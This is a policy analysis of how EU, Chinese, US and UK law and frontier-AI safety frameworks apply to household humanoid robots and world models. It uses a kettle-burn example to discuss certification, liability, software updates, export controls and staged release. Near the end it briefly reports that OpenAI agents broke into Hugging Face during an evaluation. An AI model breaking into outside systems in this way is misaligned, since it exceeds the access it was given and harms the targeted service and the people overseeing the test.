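The most relevant European law is the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but IBF Solutions reports that the EU later corrected the date. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, considers the treatment of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" a central feature of the regulation.

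But the regulation may not cover the family's robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment already apply to them. The example in the regulation's introduction is a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A humanoid sold for housework is also intended for domestic use and has a wireless connection, so its manufacturer could argue that it is a household appliance. A regulator could reply that a walking machine with two arms has little in common with a washing machine. According to the introduction, manufacturers should also allow for consumers who know less about machinery than professionals, so the regulation is not only for factories.

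At least one company has treated its humanoid as machinery. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that AiMOGA, part of the Chinese carmaker Chery, obtained certificates for its robot Mornine under EU rules on machinery, radio equipment and cybersecurity. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland assessed the robot. These certificates don't settle how the law would classify another humanoid sold for housework.

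If the family's robot is an appliance, the rules on electrical and radio equipment apply instead. The General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect in December 2024, also applies, according to Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026). It requires consumer products to be safe, but it was not written with walking robots in mind and has no test for whether a robot can carry a kettle safely.

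### Who has to test the update?

If the robot counts as machinery, its manufacturer must assess the risks before selling it and show that it meets the regulation's health and safety requirements. The EU made this solely the manufacturer's responsibility because the manufacturer knows the design best.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, outside assessment is compulsory for only six categories, including vehicle servicing lifts and safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Perlo and colleagues write more broadly that outside evaluators test whether machines meet the requirements.

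A household robot might fall outside the machine-learning category, and the manufacturer might then be able to sell it based only on its own tests. If a conventional controller limits the arm's speed and stops it near people, the manufacturer could argue that the VLA model has no safety function. It could also argue that a model isn't self-evolving if it changes only when the manufacturer replaces it. A separate controller is good engineering, but it doesn't check whether the model chooses sensible actions.

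The update raises a further problem. The regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which has to meet all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine now needs either guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

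The family's update fails the first condition because the manufacturer planned it. The manufacturer should instead have considered it in the original risk assessment, which has to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the robot. A manufacturer can easily foresee that it will send updates, but it is much harder to assess in 2027 how a model trained in 2029 will carry a kettle.

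The owner might also install another company's model, a change the manufacturer did not plan. A family that does this for its own use is exempt from reassessing the robot, but a business might have to. Even so, if the new model's only fault is that it gives knives to children, the robot doesn't need stronger legs and may not need a new guard. The change could then fall outside the definition even though it made the robot far more dangerous.

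Perlo and colleagues found another unclear provision, which requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times to keep it safe. They ask whether correcting a machine means intervening while it moves, sending it a new model, or something else. They also ask who is supposed to watch for problems. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate in this case because it can compare thousands of robots before and after an update, while a family has only one robot and might not know about the update.

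### Moving AI rules into machinery law

The EU's AI Act was meant to add a second set of duties. It classifies AI systems mainly by their use, so two identical humanoids can face different rules. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that a humanoid may be high-risk if, for example, a company uses it in a workplace or for biometric identification. The company responsible must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, provide human oversight and monitor the system after sale. A low-risk use brings only limited duties to inform people.

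In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The same amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, also removed machinery from the part of the Act where these duties apply directly, to avoid overlapping requirements.

The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission does this through "delegated acts", a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission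 writes.

| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The General Product Safety Regulation |
| December 2026 | New product liability rules that cover software |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

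A robot sold as machinery in 2027 could therefore spend more than a year in people's homes before the detailed AI requirements apply, though the general safety requirements would apply in the meantime. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks using current technical standards, even without official European ones, and to take account of the state of science and technology. The advice is sensible, but it leaves each company to decide what counts as adequate evidence that a VLA model is safe.

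The Omnibus also clarified a grace period for AI systems that remain directly under the AI Act. If a company has sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A robot that receives a new VLA model every few months would probably not stay exempt for long if regulators count a new model as a significant design change.

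### A gentle robot with a knife

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation set general requirements, and technical standards give engineers a way to meet them. Standards are usually voluntary, but if the EU has officially recognised a standard, regulators presume that a product built to it meets the requirements the standard covers.

Perlo and colleagues discuss two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers risk assessment, controls and stopping functions for industrial robots. ISO 13482 is for robots that provide services or personal care. It emphasises reliable sensors, handling uncertainty, and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor.

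In practice, robot safety has mostly meant preventing a moving machine from hitting or trapping someone, or limiting how hard it can press if it does. These measures suit a factory arm, which usually hurts people by moving into them. They do much less to prevent the accident that Alt and colleagues describe, in which a robot gently hands a knife to a toddler.

If a rule barred robots from pressing on a person with more than 100 newtons of force, a robot could still hold out a knife to a child. Holding up a 200-gram knife takes about 2 newtons, one-fiftieth of the limit, and the robot wouldn't have to touch the child.

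These standards do require manufacturers to assess risks, and a careful engineer would include sharp objects and children in that assessment, but the safeguards are harder to test. Engineers can measure how far a robot travels after someone presses the stop button, but they have no equally established way to test whether it understands which objects it should keep from which people. Benchmarks such as ASIMOV-Agentic come closest, though they are research tools and passing them is not a legal requirement.

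The Machinery Regulation has a rule that looks more useful. A machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space" (quoted in Perlo et al.). This is a strict limit for a welding arm in a cage, but a housework robot's movement space is the whole home, and its task includes handing people knives. The manufacturer could exclude handing knives to children, but the robot would then have to recognise a child, and the fixed limit was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

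Humanoids also create a more familiar physical danger, because they can fall over. Cutting the power normally makes an arm bolted to the floor safer, but it may cause a robot that has to keep its balance to collapse. A stop button that only cuts the power could therefore injure the person who pressed it. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases as much energy as a 6 kg bowling ball dropped from 8 metres.

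Standards for balancing robots need to specify what the machine should do before its motors switch off, such as kneeling. ISO announced in May 2025 that it intended to write a standard for humanoids. Perlo and colleagues want such standards to also cover cybersecurity and resistance to manipulation. They also want them to require a "black box" that records what a robot sensed in the minutes before an accident and, if possible, its reasoning during that time.

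### Who pays for the burn?

The visitor's best claim in the EU is probably under the new Product Liability Directive, which Osborne Clarke says applies from December 2026. A Fair Observer opinion article notes that the directive expressly covers software and AI systems. The visitor has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

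Under the directive, if an update under the manufacturer's control makes a robot unsafe, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. If another company supplied a defective VLA model as a component, she may be able to claim against that company too. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after the rules take effect, so a robot that the family bought in November 2026 would probably fall under the older law, even if the update arrived two years later.

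She would still need evidence, and the robot's logs might show that it took the same corner at 0.5 metres per second before the update and 0.8 afterwards. According to Perlo and colleagues, the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. A company can satisfy both rules by keeping the data for a year, although Perlo and colleagues call them contradictory. The bigger problem is that the logs may no longer exist if a visitor waits 14 months to see a lawyer.

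The directive also makes proof easier in other ways. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This might protect it when a neural network fails in a truly surprising way. It should not help much here, because an engineer could have discovered the defect by having the updated robot carry a full kettle around a corner.

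Rules for self-driving cars assign responsibility differently. Perlo and colleagues explain that under German law, the "keeper" of a highly automated car, roughly its owner, is liable for injuries regardless of fault. A similar rule for the kettle would make the family pay for injuries caused by an update it had no part in designing. Insurance could spread the cost, as it does with cars, but the family still couldn't make the software safer.

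The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, responsible while a car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues recommend defining a similar role for other robots. The visitor would then know whom to claim against, and the company could settle with its suppliers afterwards. The company could also test the next update, so this approach fits better than the German rule. Perlo and colleagues caution that such roles were probably easier to introduce for cars, because lawmakers could build on existing rules for drivers and vehicles.

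### China's proposed standards

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited comments on plans to write nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). The comment period ran from 3 to 9 December. Some news reports mistakenly described the plans as draft standards.

Most of the attention went to a standard on ethical design. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists its planned contents. Robots would have to make clear that they are robots, and could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. A user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact, and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one button. Each robot would carry a unique identifier that nobody could alter. The standard would also require informed consent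 for data collection and permanent deletion of a robot's data when the owner scraps the robot.

The products that prompted these concerns already exist. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) reports that UBTech introduced humanoid companions in June with silicone skin and more than 20 emotional expressions and states. The premium versions cost about $137,000. A robot like this could obey every limit on force and speed and still harm a lonely owner by making them dependent on it.

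Other parts of the package matter more for the visitor with the burnt arm. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the package also covers electrical and mechanical safety, recording systems and device management. A good recording system, together with the identifier, could help investigators work out which robot spilled the water and what it was doing at the time. Whether a manufacturer will have to repeat its safety tests after an update depends on texts that have not been written yet.

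ABC Color reports an 18-month period for writing the standards. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be ready around the middle of 2028, at about the same time as the EU's AI requirements for machinery. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard, along with universities and public bodies. The companies know how the robots work, but they also have an interest in rules their current products can meet.

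These plans are part of a larger programme. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry's August draft sets 2028 as the target date for those standards, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. The draft includes methods for testing robots and grading their abilities. According to Global Times, a separate measure intended to control military uses requires export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026.

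Perlo and colleagues note that Chinese officials announced rules for remote software updates to self-driving cars, because an update can introduce a bug or conceal a defect. Similar rules for humanoids would cover the kettle case, in which the family's robot became dangerous after an update.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the US, most consumer products can go on sale without a federal agency's approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous products afterwards, and an injured person can sue, usually under state law. A defect claim often depends on whether the product was defective when the company sold it, so the claim is harder to make if a later update introduced the fault. The visitor might have a stronger claim that the manufacturer was negligent in releasing the update. If the robot had burned a warehouse worker, federal workplace rules would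 also apply, since employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

Perlo and colleagues found that the most developed US rules applied to specific kinds of machine. A proposed federal programme for self-driving cars would make participating manufacturers disclose what simulations they trained the car in, where it is meant to operate and how they oversee it. The same information would be valuable for a household humanoid, but Perlo and colleagues could not identify which agency would be responsible for collecting it.

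The US already requires drones to broadcast their identity and location. The UK requires them to be able to land safely if a system fails or the connection drops. A comparable rule for humanoid robots might require them to put down what they are carrying and sit if they lose contact with their server. This would be particularly useful for robots whose models run in the cloud, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 does.

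### What has changed since 2025

Perlo and colleagues recommended changes in five areas. The table compares the gaps they found with later developments.

| Gap in 2025 | What they recommended | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable way to certify robots that move freely through homes and public places | Compulsory safety tests before use, stricter for riskier robots | EU machinery rules apply from January 2027, but most manufacturers can assess their own products |
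| Few good safety benchmarks | More research, including tests that combine vision, language and action | Researchers have released several, but no law reviewed here requires robots to pass them |
| Unclear rules on monitoring after sale | Black boxes and clearer oversight | The EU must add AI monitoring rules by August 2028, and China plans a standard for recording systems |
| Unclear liability for autonomous robots | A clearly designated responsible party | New EU rules cover software and updates |
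| Little preparation for lost jobs, concentrated power or emotional attachment | Support for displaced workers, possible taxes, and research on dependence | China has proposed limits on emotional dependence |

Liability rules have improved most, at least in the EU, while certification has improved less. Perlo and colleagues want each robot to come with a model card that describes its training, its safety test results and the settings it was designed for. A government could then restrict the robot to those settings. They also mention the stricter option of allowing only robots that developers have quantitatively proved safe. That option now looks further away because the British programme they cite has since made cybersecurity its first priority.

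Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that black boxes create privacy risks. A recording that explains how the visitor was burned may also contain a family argument or somebody getting dressed, and a hacker could steal it. As a compromise, the robot could overwrite its recordings every few minutes unless it detects an accident. But if a robot gently hands someone a knife, it may not register this as an accident until much later, after it has overwritten the recording.

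### Is product law enough?

There is a good case for relying mainly on existing product law. A general duty to sell safe products can cover hazards that no legislator thought of, so the law doesn't need a separate clause for each one, such as a knife near a toddler. Liability gives manufacturers a financial reason to find those hazards. Specific rules might become outdated quickly, or make companies concentrate on passing a particular test.

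The EU partly accepted this view when it moved the AI requirements for machines into product-safety law. Perlo and colleagues agree that more regulation isn't always better, and that a company with unusually safe robots might win customers, as Apple has by marketing privacy. They worry that uncertain liability could discourage companies from making useful robots. Fair Observer argues that existing rules "point in the right direction" and that the main problem is fragmentation, because a warehouse machine and a care robot can fall under different laws even when they raise similar safety questions.

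But liability makes companies careful only if enough injured people win compensation. Suppose that thorough testing of an update costs €5 million and would prevent 100 burns, each causing €100,000 of harm. Testing saves the company money if every victim is fully compensated, because it would otherwise owe €10 million. But if only 40 victims can prove their case, the company would pay €4 million in compensation, which is less than the tests cost. The EU's new rules on evidence should raise the share who succeed, but they can't help someone who never finds out that an update caused the accident.

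Compensation also comes after the injury, while an update can reach every robot in a fleet overnight. A modest addition to product law would address this. It could require manufacturers to repeat a fixed set of household tests after any update that changes how a robot moves or chooses its actions, and to send the update to a small number of robots first. The tests could include carrying a full kettle around a corner and refusing to hand a knife to a child-sized dummy, which regulators could assess without understanding how a VLA model works internally. The law could also require manufacturers to keep the relevant logs for as long as an injured person can bring a claim.

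## Could the building of these capabilities itself be governed?

Product law takes effect when a robot is offered for sale. A household robot sold in 2029 might run on a model trained in 2028 on recordings made in 2027. A government could check or slow the work at any of those points. Some rules for the most powerful AI models already apply during development, but their drafters mostly had language models in mind.

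### Too small to count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Engineers estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a hypothetical robot model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, this gives

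6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²²

which is about 240 times below the threshold. With the same data, the model would need about 1.7 trillion parameters to reach it. Robot developers have good reasons to avoid that size. A model that sends an arm new targets 50 times a second can't take long over each one, and a model that runs on the robot has to fit on its computer.

A threshold 240 times lower would cover this model, but also many harmless ones. For example, training a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes the same number of operations, and that chatbot can't perform physical tasks.

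The present threshold may cover some robot models, because developers often build them from much larger general models. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities are comparable. But the training that turns a model into a robot controller may add very little computation. Meta's researchers needed only 62 hours of robot data to train V-JEPA 2 to control a robot arm. Training compute roughly indicates how much a model knows about the world, but it is a very poor guide to whether the model can act on that knowledge.

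### What developers have promised to watch for

Several AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities and commit to safeguards once a model reaches those capabilities. The first two rows below come from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The third comes from a version of Anthropic's framework that the company has since replaced.

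| Framework | Capabilities with thresholds | Threshold closest to physical action |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; stealth and situational awareness | Help with carrying out a weapons attack |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Making a biological threat with connected equipment and no human help |
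| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; AI research | Help with making weapons |
| Meta, 2025 | Cyberattacks; help with chemical or biological weapons | Help with making weapons |

None of these documents sets a general threshold for physical action. OpenAI's comes closest because it includes a threshold involving an automated laboratory, which acts on the world much as a robot does. If a model reached that threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

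The gap matters most at Google DeepMind, which builds its own robot models. Under its framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels poses an acceptable risk for further development and release. A robot model could learn to run a kitchen unsupervised without reaching any of them. Google DeepMind says other company practices cover other risks. It also tests its robot models on the ASIMOV benchmarks, but these tests don't commit it to holding a model back. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

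OpenAI's published criteria for adding a new danger to its list require the harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a hacker sent one malicious command to a million household robots, and one robot in 500 gravely injured somebody, there would be 2,000 victims at once. This case meets most of the criteria, at least once a million such robots exist, but it isn't yet measurable because nobody has a test that closely tracks the danger. Physical action would fit on OpenAI's second list, which is for dangers that need more research before OpenAI can measure them.

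OpenAI could add it to the next version of the *Preparedness Framework*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a new version was in preparation. Otherwise, the omission could carry over into legal compliance, because OpenAI (2026) treats the framework as the foundation for meeting California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice.

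Robot companies seem to be further behind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Nvidia and Amazon, but no company that makes only robots. This is weak evidence, since METR was looking for policies on frontier AI, and a robot maker could publish its safety commitments in another form.

### Questions for policymakers

Tran's primer for the Institute for Security and Technology puts four sets of questions to governments:

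- Which existing rules cover world models, and who has the authority to test and certify systems that use them in weapons or critical infrastructure?
- Has AI policy kept up as the frontier moves from language models to world models?
- How should regulators treat systems whose faults may appear only after deployment, and can current methods of evaluation cope with them?
- Are world models a priority for strategic competitors?

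Tran partly answers these questions. On the first, US government guidance on generative AI mainly addresses language models. A Pentagon manual requires AI-enabled systems to be tested under attack, but it doesn't address whether the simulated world they were trained in was accurate. On the second, she points out that industrial firms hold sensor data that the big AI laboratories can't copy. A regulator who spoke only to chatbot companies might overlook a manufacturer with an excellent world model of jet engines. She answers yes to the last question because a 2025 Chinese research roadmap made building world models a priority.

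The third set is the hardest, because it casts doubt on testing before release, which is what the frontier frameworks rely on.

### Testing a model before release

A developer could fill the gap in its framework by adding a threshold for physical action. It might promise that before releasing a model that can do a day's housework in an unfamiliar home, it will let outsiders try to trick the model into hurting a dummy. Such a test would show what a model can do with a body, which a count of operations can't. The promise would bind only the companies that made it, unless a legislature required the test for all of them. In their Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues add that outsiders should choose the test conditions as well as run the tests.

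A model's physical abilities depend on its body. Suppose a model fails to open a childproof medicine bottle with a two-fingered gripper, and the testers record that it can't. A customer then fits a better hand and trains the model on a few hundred examples. The test result no longer holds, and the developer may never find out.

Zhang and colleagues expect companies to game or outgrow thresholds that apply to one type of world model, because single networks increasingly generate images, simulate physics and plan actions together. They would instead tie safeguards to the setting in which people use a system. This covers changes that a customer makes, such as fitting a robot with a new hand, but it delays the check, because a developer may not know the setting until there is a customer.

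### Inspecting the training world

Zhang and colleagues also want someone to validate the learned environments in which developers train and test robots. They propose that the US standards agency, NIST, develop shared methods, while the agencies responsible for each industry define the relevant conditions. Until those methods are ready, existing safety regulators should keep requiring thorough field tests.

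Governments could start by setting rules for what they buy. A city that wants a self-driving shuttle needs to know how it handles rare dangers, but often only the seller has a detailed simulator. The city then can't tell whether the shuttle is safe or just does well under conditions the seller picked. Zhang and colleagues would give such buyers the right to examine the simulator, together with tests on real roads. But a purchasing rule applies only to companies that sell to governments, so the maker of a household robot could ignore it.

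Field tests are also slow. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in 10,000 days. Even if no injuries occur, the test needs about 30,000 robot-days, because a robot exactly at the limit would get through that many unharmed with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A hundred robots would take 300 days. A developer that replaced its model every three months would never finish testing one.

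### Controlling the data

Regulating robot data looks like a natural way to slow the development of these capabilities, because companies can't scrape it from the web. Zhang and colleagues say the scarcest input to world models is recordings that pair what a robot senses with what it does. A regulator could ask companies for records of where these recordings came from, and privacy law already covers those made in people's homes.

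In Europe, developers have to decide before training which personal data they need. In *Data-hungry World Models*, an article from the French data protection authority, Chatellier (2026) warns that this principle is hard to apply when developers want as much sensory data as possible. Smart glasses could supply video of everyday tasks from the wearer's point of view, and touch recordings may be personal and sensitive too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers keep raw recordings only until they have validated a simulator, then delete whatever they no longer need for validation.

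Privacy law would do little to slow the development of these capabilities, because it doesn't cover a robot arm that practises on cups in an empty laboratory. A shortage of robot training data may not slow development for long either. A company with 100 remote-controlled robots working eight hours a day would record 800 hours daily, twice the roughly 400 hours of household chores in π0.5's training data. Finding 100 different homes would take longer, but a company with enough money could do it.

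Governments may also want to make robot data more widely available. Zhang and colleagues worry that a few companies will control the best data, so they recommend public funding for shared collections that universities and startups can use. This would help independent researchers find faults, but it would also help new companies build robots. A government that funds shared data can't also slow development by keeping data scarce.

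### Export licences

American export controls have focused on computer chips. In a March 2026 analysis summarised by Tran, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that these controls miss the "physical loop", the industrial data that China generates by using AI in its factories and robots. Chinese factories can still record data from their own machines when chip shipments are blocked.

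China has chosen to control the robots. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) sets out the rules that apply from 29 December 2026. An exporter needs a licence if a robot meets any one of these criteria:

| Property | Robots with feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with batteries | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without batteries | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
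| Stable operation | At 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below | At 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below |
| Radio or satellite link | Any | Any |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Inspectors can use scales, a stopwatch and a tape measure to check a robot against the limits on weight, speed, jumping and climbing. The announcement, reproduced in full in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), also requires exporters to declare the figures for products close to the limits. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they question a declaration.

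China's export control criteria for robots measure strength and endurance, so they can miss an intelligent robot that is light and slow. DT Next's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* reports that finished two-legged humanoids appear largely exempt. A household humanoid could probably leave China without a licence, however capable its model was.

Limits also encourage small design changes to avoid needing a licence. A joint built for a controlled robot needs one if its torque exceeds both 200 newton-metres and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A 2 kg joint with a torque of 210 newton-metres exceeds both limits, but adding 100 grams of metal would bring it down to exactly 100 newton-metres per kilogram, which is within the limit.

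The software rules come closer to governing development. They cover simulators, data-collection systems and model-training systems designed for any kind of legged robot, along with technologies such as dexterous hands and task decision-making. They exempt motion-control technology for basic research. A general robot model that also runs on wheeled machines might not count as designed for legged robots. Software is also much easier to smuggle than an 80 kg machine.

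The controls apply only to exports, so they don't restrict what Chinese companies develop or sell within China. China's commerce ministry says the purpose is to prevent military use, such as reconnaissance. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that the controls could also signal that China intends to exploit its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains.

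Analysts disagree about the effect of China's export controls on advanced robots. In HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs*, the technology analyst Rui Ma expects little effect, because many of Unitree's four-legged robots are too small and light to need a licence. UA.News reports that Citi considers Unitree particularly exposed, since 40% of its revenue comes from abroad.

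### Releasing robots in stages

If some faults appear only after deployment, regulators could limit how many people a faulty robot can reach. Tran expects regulation of world models to rely more on monitoring, recall and liability. She also suggests safeguards that don't depend on tests of behaviour, such as monitors that can stop a running system.

Suppose a robot seriously injures someone once in 10,000 days of use, and its maker must wait 30 days before each increase in the number of robots.

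| Robots in use | Expected serious injuries in 30 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 30 | Almost certain |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | Almost certain |

The fault would probably show up at the second stage, after about three injuries. Regulators could also expand the robot's permitted jobs in stages, so that it carried cold drinks for a few months before it carried kettles.

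This approach binds whoever controls the robots' software, and it depends on owners reporting injuries. If they reported only a third, the chance of hearing about one at the second stage would fall from 95% to 63%. Stages also give little protection against deliberate harm, because a hacker could wait until the fleet was large. The regulator also needs the power to move a company back a stage, but that power is of little use if the robots no longer respond to a recall.

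### Paying for safety first

Governments can also change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues come close to this idea when they ask the government to fund "measurement science" (benchmarks and systems for reporting incidents) as research, ahead of the rules that will depend on it.

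Funding safety work meets less resistance than licensing because it doesn't force anyone to do anything, but the same work can also advance capabilities. A more accurate simulation of sloshing water, for example, helps inspectors find robots that spill and helps manufacturers train more capable ones. A funder who wanted safety to improve faster than capabilities would start with work that adds much less to what robots can do, such as a public register of robot injuries or a separate controller that stops a robot arm near a child.

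### Regulate uses, compete or slow down?

LeCun has long argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave research alone. The same model can have very different uses, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of one that guides aid through a disaster zone but could also guide a weapon through it. Limiting the research would block both uses, while a rule about weapons would block only the second. As Chatellier reports, LeCun told the newspaper *Libération* in March 2026 that society and its democratic institutions, rather than people like him, should decide the best use of AI.

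His position is stronger for robots than for software agents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a rule about finished products would have applied too late. A robot arm in a laboratory can injure only the people near it. His position weakens once companies train robots in customers' homes, because research and use then happen in the same place.

Others fear that early limits would give a rival the lead. Tran wants American and allied laboratories to lead in world models, and warns that China has a deliberate, state-backed lead. Zhang and colleagues argue that early deployment makes a leader hard to displace because it produces data and helps set standards. Their institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, though it says funders have no influence over its research.

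A short delay may set a country back only modestly. If its humanoid shipments would otherwise double every 16 months, a six-month pause would leave them about 23% lower than without it. The loss would be larger if the leader's data gave it a growing advantage. But China, the rival, also faces constraints because it is introducing export licences and planning compulsory safety standards. Zhang and colleagues also warn that speed without reliable, auditable systems creates weaknesses.

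One argument for slowing down is that if no benchmark can show that a world model is safe enough for critical uses, a company that deploys one widely is testing it on its customers. More time would let researchers build such benchmarks before hospitals and households depend on the machines.

OpenAI set a precedent for a voluntary pause in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that the company's next model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI had defined the critical level in advance, but no company has published an equivalent for a robot model.

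A pause also harms people, such as a worker who has to enter the site of a chemical leak because no robot can do it yet. The choice of what to pause matters too. If a government stopped research on world models but let sales continue, families would have robots that couldn't predict a spill. It could instead limit how many robots may carry boiling water unsupervised until field tests were complete, while researchers kept improving the robots' predictions.
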